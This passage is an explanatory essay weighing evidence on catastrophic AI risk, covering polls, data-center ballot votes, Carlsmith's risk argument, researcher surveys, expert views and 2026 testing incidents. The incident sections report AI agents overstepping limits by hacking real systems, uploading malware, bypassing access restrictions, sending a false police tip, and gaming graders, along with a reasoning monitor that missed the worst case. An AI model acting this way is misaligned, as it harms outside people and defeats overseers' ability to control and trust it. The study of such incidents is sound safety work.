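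Polls show no sign that the warnings of September 2026 sharply raised public concern about the pace of AI, though they were as likely as anything to do so. In February, 63 percent of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 71 percent said so in a May poll by YouGov (2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a figure of 64 percent from a September poll by the AP-NORC Center. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the figures could hide a small change.

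Americans want the government to act. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it should prioritize keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, as Labow (2026) also reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People hold both worries at once, as Hoes and Gilardi's results would suggest. Slightly under half called competing with China highly important, though that argument has worked best on officials. But 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, and that figure has barely changed since 2023.

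Although the public fears AI and doubts its government, it doesn't seem to defer to the experts who build the technology. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies. Nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development. The institute campaigns for a pause, so its questions should be treated with some caution, but the answers fit the other polls.

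Fear of AI has also hurt the companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* describes founders who seem baffled when people believe their warnings. According to Fortune (2026), the man accused of attacking Altman's house in April 2026 had written a manifesto about AI causing human extinction. Fortune attributes the wider backlash to warnings about jobs, rising electricity bills and the danger to children.

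### Votes against data centers

People who live near a proposed data center can act on their opinion of AI by supporting or opposing it. In a Politico poll described by RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37 percent of respondents would support a new data center in their area and 28 percent would oppose it. Support fell to 23 percent if the data center would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. Altman had told the public that more computing power might lead to a cure for cancer, but that prospect was apparently worth less than $5 a month to many of the people who were otherwise willing to have a data center nearby.

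The industry's defeats in the November ballot measures, which Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026), fit that poll. But people were voting on data centers, not on whether AI will save or destroy humanity. A resident who believes the promises about cures may still want the data center built in another town.

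## Independent evidence on whether the danger is real

Whether AI could kill people does not depend on whether AI executives are sincere, or on whether residents distrust them and vote against a data center. Readers can set the companies' statements aside and examine the argument for danger, ask researchers who work elsewhere, and look at what outside testers have found.

### From capability to loss of control

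The argument begins with the observation that AI keeps getting more capable and that nobody has found a reason it would stop at the human level. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025), an introduction from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best.

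METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, has since used internal data that Anthropic provided to check part of Amodei's claim that AI began to speed up its own development in the summer of 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers go faster, so the public has to trust METR on much of this.

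Engineers train a language model by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting its billions of internal numbers so that whatever led to a high score becomes more likely. They don't write a goal into it. If a model earns points whenever its code passes a set of tests, it can learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, and if the scoring misses the tampering, more training will strengthen the habit. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has the goal its makers intended, since a model with a different goal could score just as well and behave differently when no one is checking.

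Bostrom points out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference. Even without being conscious, a capable enough system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to behave well during tests, copy itself to other computers and stop people from correcting it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith put numbers on a longer version of this argument in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He then worked for a foundation that pays for AI safety research, and he has since joined Anthropic. He gave a 65 percent chance that people would be able to build the relevant kind of AI by 2070, and an 80 percent chance that they would have strong incentives to do so. He put the chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones at 40 percent. He gave 65 percent to some systems then seeking power in very damaging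 ways, 40 percent to this growing until humanity lost control for good, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so he could multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent.

A reader who thinks recent progress has made the first two steps certain would get an overall estimate of about 10 percent, and Carlsmith later raised his own estimate above that. A reader who also halves the estimates for how hard safety is and how far the damage would spread would get about 2.5 percent. These numbers are guesses, but two people who disagree can use them to find the step where they differ.

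### What surveys of researchers can show

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question dates from the autumn of 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The researchers randomly varied the wording of the question about catastrophe between respondents.

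| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The mean is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high numbers. If five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 62 percent, their median is 5 and their mean is 16. People who want to alarm others will therefore quote the mean rather than the median, which suits those who want to calm them.

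The answers also varied illogically with the wording. The median estimate for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way, though the first can't be more likely than the second. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. All three wordings also combine extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how many respondents expected people to die.

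Wording affected the dates even more. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every *occupation*, the 50% date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close. These researchers don't seem to have had a settled forecast.

Only about 15 percent of the people invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. Suppose the people who replied gave an average risk of 16 percent and the rest would have given 4 percent. The average for everyone invited would then be just under 6 percent. The survey may also be biased in the other direction, since people who think AI could end the world have a reason not to spend their careers building it. And expertise in an AI field such as image recognition doesn't include expertise in how civilizations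 collapse.

Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events, were less worried about extinction than AI specialists were. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the specialists gave a median chance of 3 percent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.38 percent. The tournament also asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists expected it in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' larger error is a reason to trust them less on the speed of AI progress, though they could still be right that AI is unlikely to cause extinction.

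In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the technical name for the idea in the last step of the argument above. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

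Field suggests explaining the concepts better, but familiarity may not cause the worry. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about how it might go wrong. Still, the result makes the calm of most AI researchers weaker evidence against the danger, because many of them had never encountered the argument for it.

### Hinton, Bengio and Christiano in the autumn of 2026

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 after ten years so he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In September 2026, a BBC interviewer asked him about Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent risk of extinction within a decade, and he called it "not unreasonable", according to Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Hinton's own estimates show serious worry, but they vary too much to be treated as measurements of the risk. Bensinger and colleagues quote him as saying that he would tell governments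 there was a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, wrote *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* in October 2026. He doesn't work at a frontier company, but he runs LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI. LawZero depends on donors who share his fears, including Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in Anthropic. Even so, it's hard to see how Anthropic could profit from Bengio advising its staff to quit.

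Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He is the least independent of the three, since he had joined OpenAI's board two months earlier, but readers can judge his reasoning without trusting him. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

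These people are also closely connected. METR began as a team inside a research center that Christiano founded, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Their agreement, like that of the companies' own staff, isn't independent confirmation. Hinton and Bengio are partial exceptions because they became seriously alarmed only around 2023, after decades of building neural networks, when being alarmed meant regretting part of their life's work.

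### What outside testers found

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

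This verdict contradicts anyone who says that today's products are about to kill people. But it gives only temporary support to those who dismiss the danger, because the reason for calm will disappear as the models improve, and METR found that they were improving unusually fast.

The review was light, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. METR had much better access for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning. Five days later, Anthropic announced in its amended share-offering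 filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but said it based this on its expectations of future models.

Britain's AI Security Institute encountered the problem directly in one of its own tests. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and gave it internet access, as a real attacker would have. The institute admits in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that its agents "took sustained action against real people" beyond their task. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute suspended its riskiest security tests and resumed most of its testing about two months later, with tighter controls on internet access and monitoring during the runs.

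This is some of the best evidence available, because a government body that exists to test AI safely has little to gain from reporting that its own test harmed outsiders. But the test did not reflect ordinary office use, since the testers had turned off the public version's safeguards and told the model to attack something.

In September, Anthropic described four similar incidents, found in its own records, in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to the public site where most programmers get their Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to get into a security firm's database.

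In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic's researchers tested this by rerunning the model from points in the record with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but it usually carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time.

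On October 9, Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on someone's server, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Anthropic judged that these cases did minimal harm.

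These are company statements, so they need the same suspicion as the others. But the agencies and firms involved could contradict them, and Anthropic has published the full record of the worst incident. The company also didn't always use the incidents to frighten people. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming the misconfiguration instead of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. A company that wanted lawmakers to fear its models would be unlikely to start by blaming a setup error.

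The incidents support the second step of the argument for danger, that training doesn't reliably produce the behavior developers intended, but they offer much less support for the last step. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had goals beyond the assigned exercise, had worked with other agents or had tried to hide what it was doing. The models weren't rebelling, but all four went too far in pursuing the exercise, which is a problem when the exercise involves hacking.

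Better tests may take a while to develop. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at the tests. Anthropic later found more severe misalignment in Mythos 5 than its pre-release checks had indicated.

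### Doubts that the last year has weakened

Some critics argue that the machines in the argument can't exist, or that the idea of them is too confused to worry about. Hanna and Bender called AGI a myth in 2025. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, called the evidence of progress toward AGI "flimsy", although he thought the people who worried about AGI were well-meaning experts rather than frauds. He found the machines he worked with fragile and "hopelessly stupid", and argued that people mistake more plausible sentences for evidence of thought.

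That suspicion was reasonable about essays and conversation, but it doesn't explain the proofs that OpenAI's models produced in the autumn of 2026, because a proof-checking program rejects invalid steps however plausible they sound. The lack of a definition of AGI also matters less than it seems, because the argument for danger depends on a system being very good at things such as planning, hacking and persuasion, whatever it is called. Salvaggio's warning about trusting brittle systems with too much authority, which is also a warning about AI, has held up better.

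*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, offers a more ambitious argument, a mathematical proof that no feasible amount of computing could produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied that the proof unjustifiably assumes, roughly, that the data on human behavior could follow any pattern, when real behavior has regularities that a learning program can exploit. Even if the proof were sound, it wouldn't rule out the danger, because a machine wouldn't have to resemble a person to be dangerous.

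Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers about the danger, which remained from 233 entries in two large databases of academic journals after they removed duplicates and papers that didn't fit. They found many bold claims with little support, such as speculative calculations of tipping points and assumptions of runaway growth. Some papers defined a dangerous AI as a conscious one, and one predicted that machines would develop motives once they became aware of their own mortality. Few discussed who would own the machines, supply their electricity or have the power to stop them.

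This is a fair criticism of that literature, and the last point also applies to the wider debate. But the argument above doesn't depend on consciousness, so refuting those papers doesn't refute it. Bareis and colleagues also acknowledge that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, and their method excluded these. They ran their search in September 2024, nearly two years before the incidents that both sides can now examine.

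### Who gets to define the danger

Ball, a science writer, objects more to the people supplying the probabilities than to the probabilities themselves. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, until even its leaders came to believe in their own special genius. Journalists then assume that whoever builds the technology knows best where it will lead.

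Ball is right that building a language model doesn't teach anyone how societies collapse, and interviewers should ask Hinton how he arrives at his numbers. But this objection applies only to claims that rest on authority. Someone who had never heard of Hinton could follow the argument about training and read what happened in nine of the British institute's 43 runs. Ball also blames the industry for imposing the story, yet he cites Bostrom's book and Stephen Hawking's warnings, neither of which came from an AI company.

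Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep learning team, offers a psychological explanation for warnings of AI doom in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch. A researcher gets attention for a mild remark about AI's dangers, so he makes a stronger one. After a few rounds, he feels obliged to stay consistent with what he has said. Ng also lists the incentives that other critics name, including favorable rules and eager investors.

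Ng's mechanism is plausible, but it applies equally to a skeptic applauded for mocking doomers. Ng invests in AI start-ups and favors open-source AI, which strict safety rules might restrict. To his credit, he adds that motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about the merits of particular policies. By that standard, his letter does little to show that the danger is small, because he calls takeover scenarios closer to science fiction than to science and then turns to why people believe in them.

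### Could a machine really kill everyone?

Gary Marcus (2026) accepts in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that superintelligence will presumably exist one day, but he has never seen a convincing explanation of how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every person. He thinks the best attempt, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is weak on this point, and that its admirers underestimate people and know nothing about how wars work.

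Yudkowsky usually replies that an amateur can't predict which moves a chess program will make against him, but can predict that he will lose. The comparison is partly right, but in chess both sides start with the same pieces and neither can cut off the other's electricity. Killing everyone would also be difficult because people live on remote islands and in submarines, and a plan that kills 99 percent of humanity would leave about 80 million survivors.

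Marcus has a strong case against confident predictions of extinction, especially by 2030, but a weaker one against a permanent loss of control, which also counts as an existential catastrophe. Conquerors have taken over many countries without killing everyone in them, because they only needed to make resistance hopeless.

Unreliability is another obstacle to a machine takeover. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that today's agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and that this gap protects people for now. If a plan has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete the plan only about 37 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed less than 1 percent of the time.

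An agent that can notice a mistake and try again will do much better than that, and a company can run thousands of copies. But a failed takeover attempt would alert people and make later attempts harder. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last. He worries more about what happens afterward, as people rebuild their work around reliable machines, than about a rebellion.

### The "normal technology" view after the summer of 2026

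Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative to the argument for danger. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they described AI as "normal technology", meaning that it might transform society, as electricity did, but people could stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

In the Hugging Face break-in in the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents were trying to find out how the company was grading them. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), writing on the first anniversary of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, count the break-in among the events that support the book. Security professionals mostly saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

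In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept points from each side and admit several mistakes. They had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, before release, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a single field such as hacking while remaining mediocre in others.

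They still think additional money is better spent on controlling agents, by restricting and monitoring what the agents can do, than on trying to give them the right goals. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They also reject the assumption that a rogue agent leads to an endless list of disasters, and would build defenses against specific ones, starting with cyberattacks. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but controlling more capable agents will take new research. This is a noticeable retreat from their earlier position that no breakthroughs were necessary, and it brings them closer to the people they disagree with.

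Their central prediction is that dangerous behavior will appear while it is still clumsy and fairly harmless, so people will have time to respond. The incidents of 2026 fit this well, since the agents left obvious traces and the public reaction was fierce. But the prediction depends on models staying bad at concealment until people have learned to control them. Anthropic tested its new monitoring systems on the records of three of its incidents. The live monitors reliably caught the behavior, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterward missed the worst case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets weren't real.
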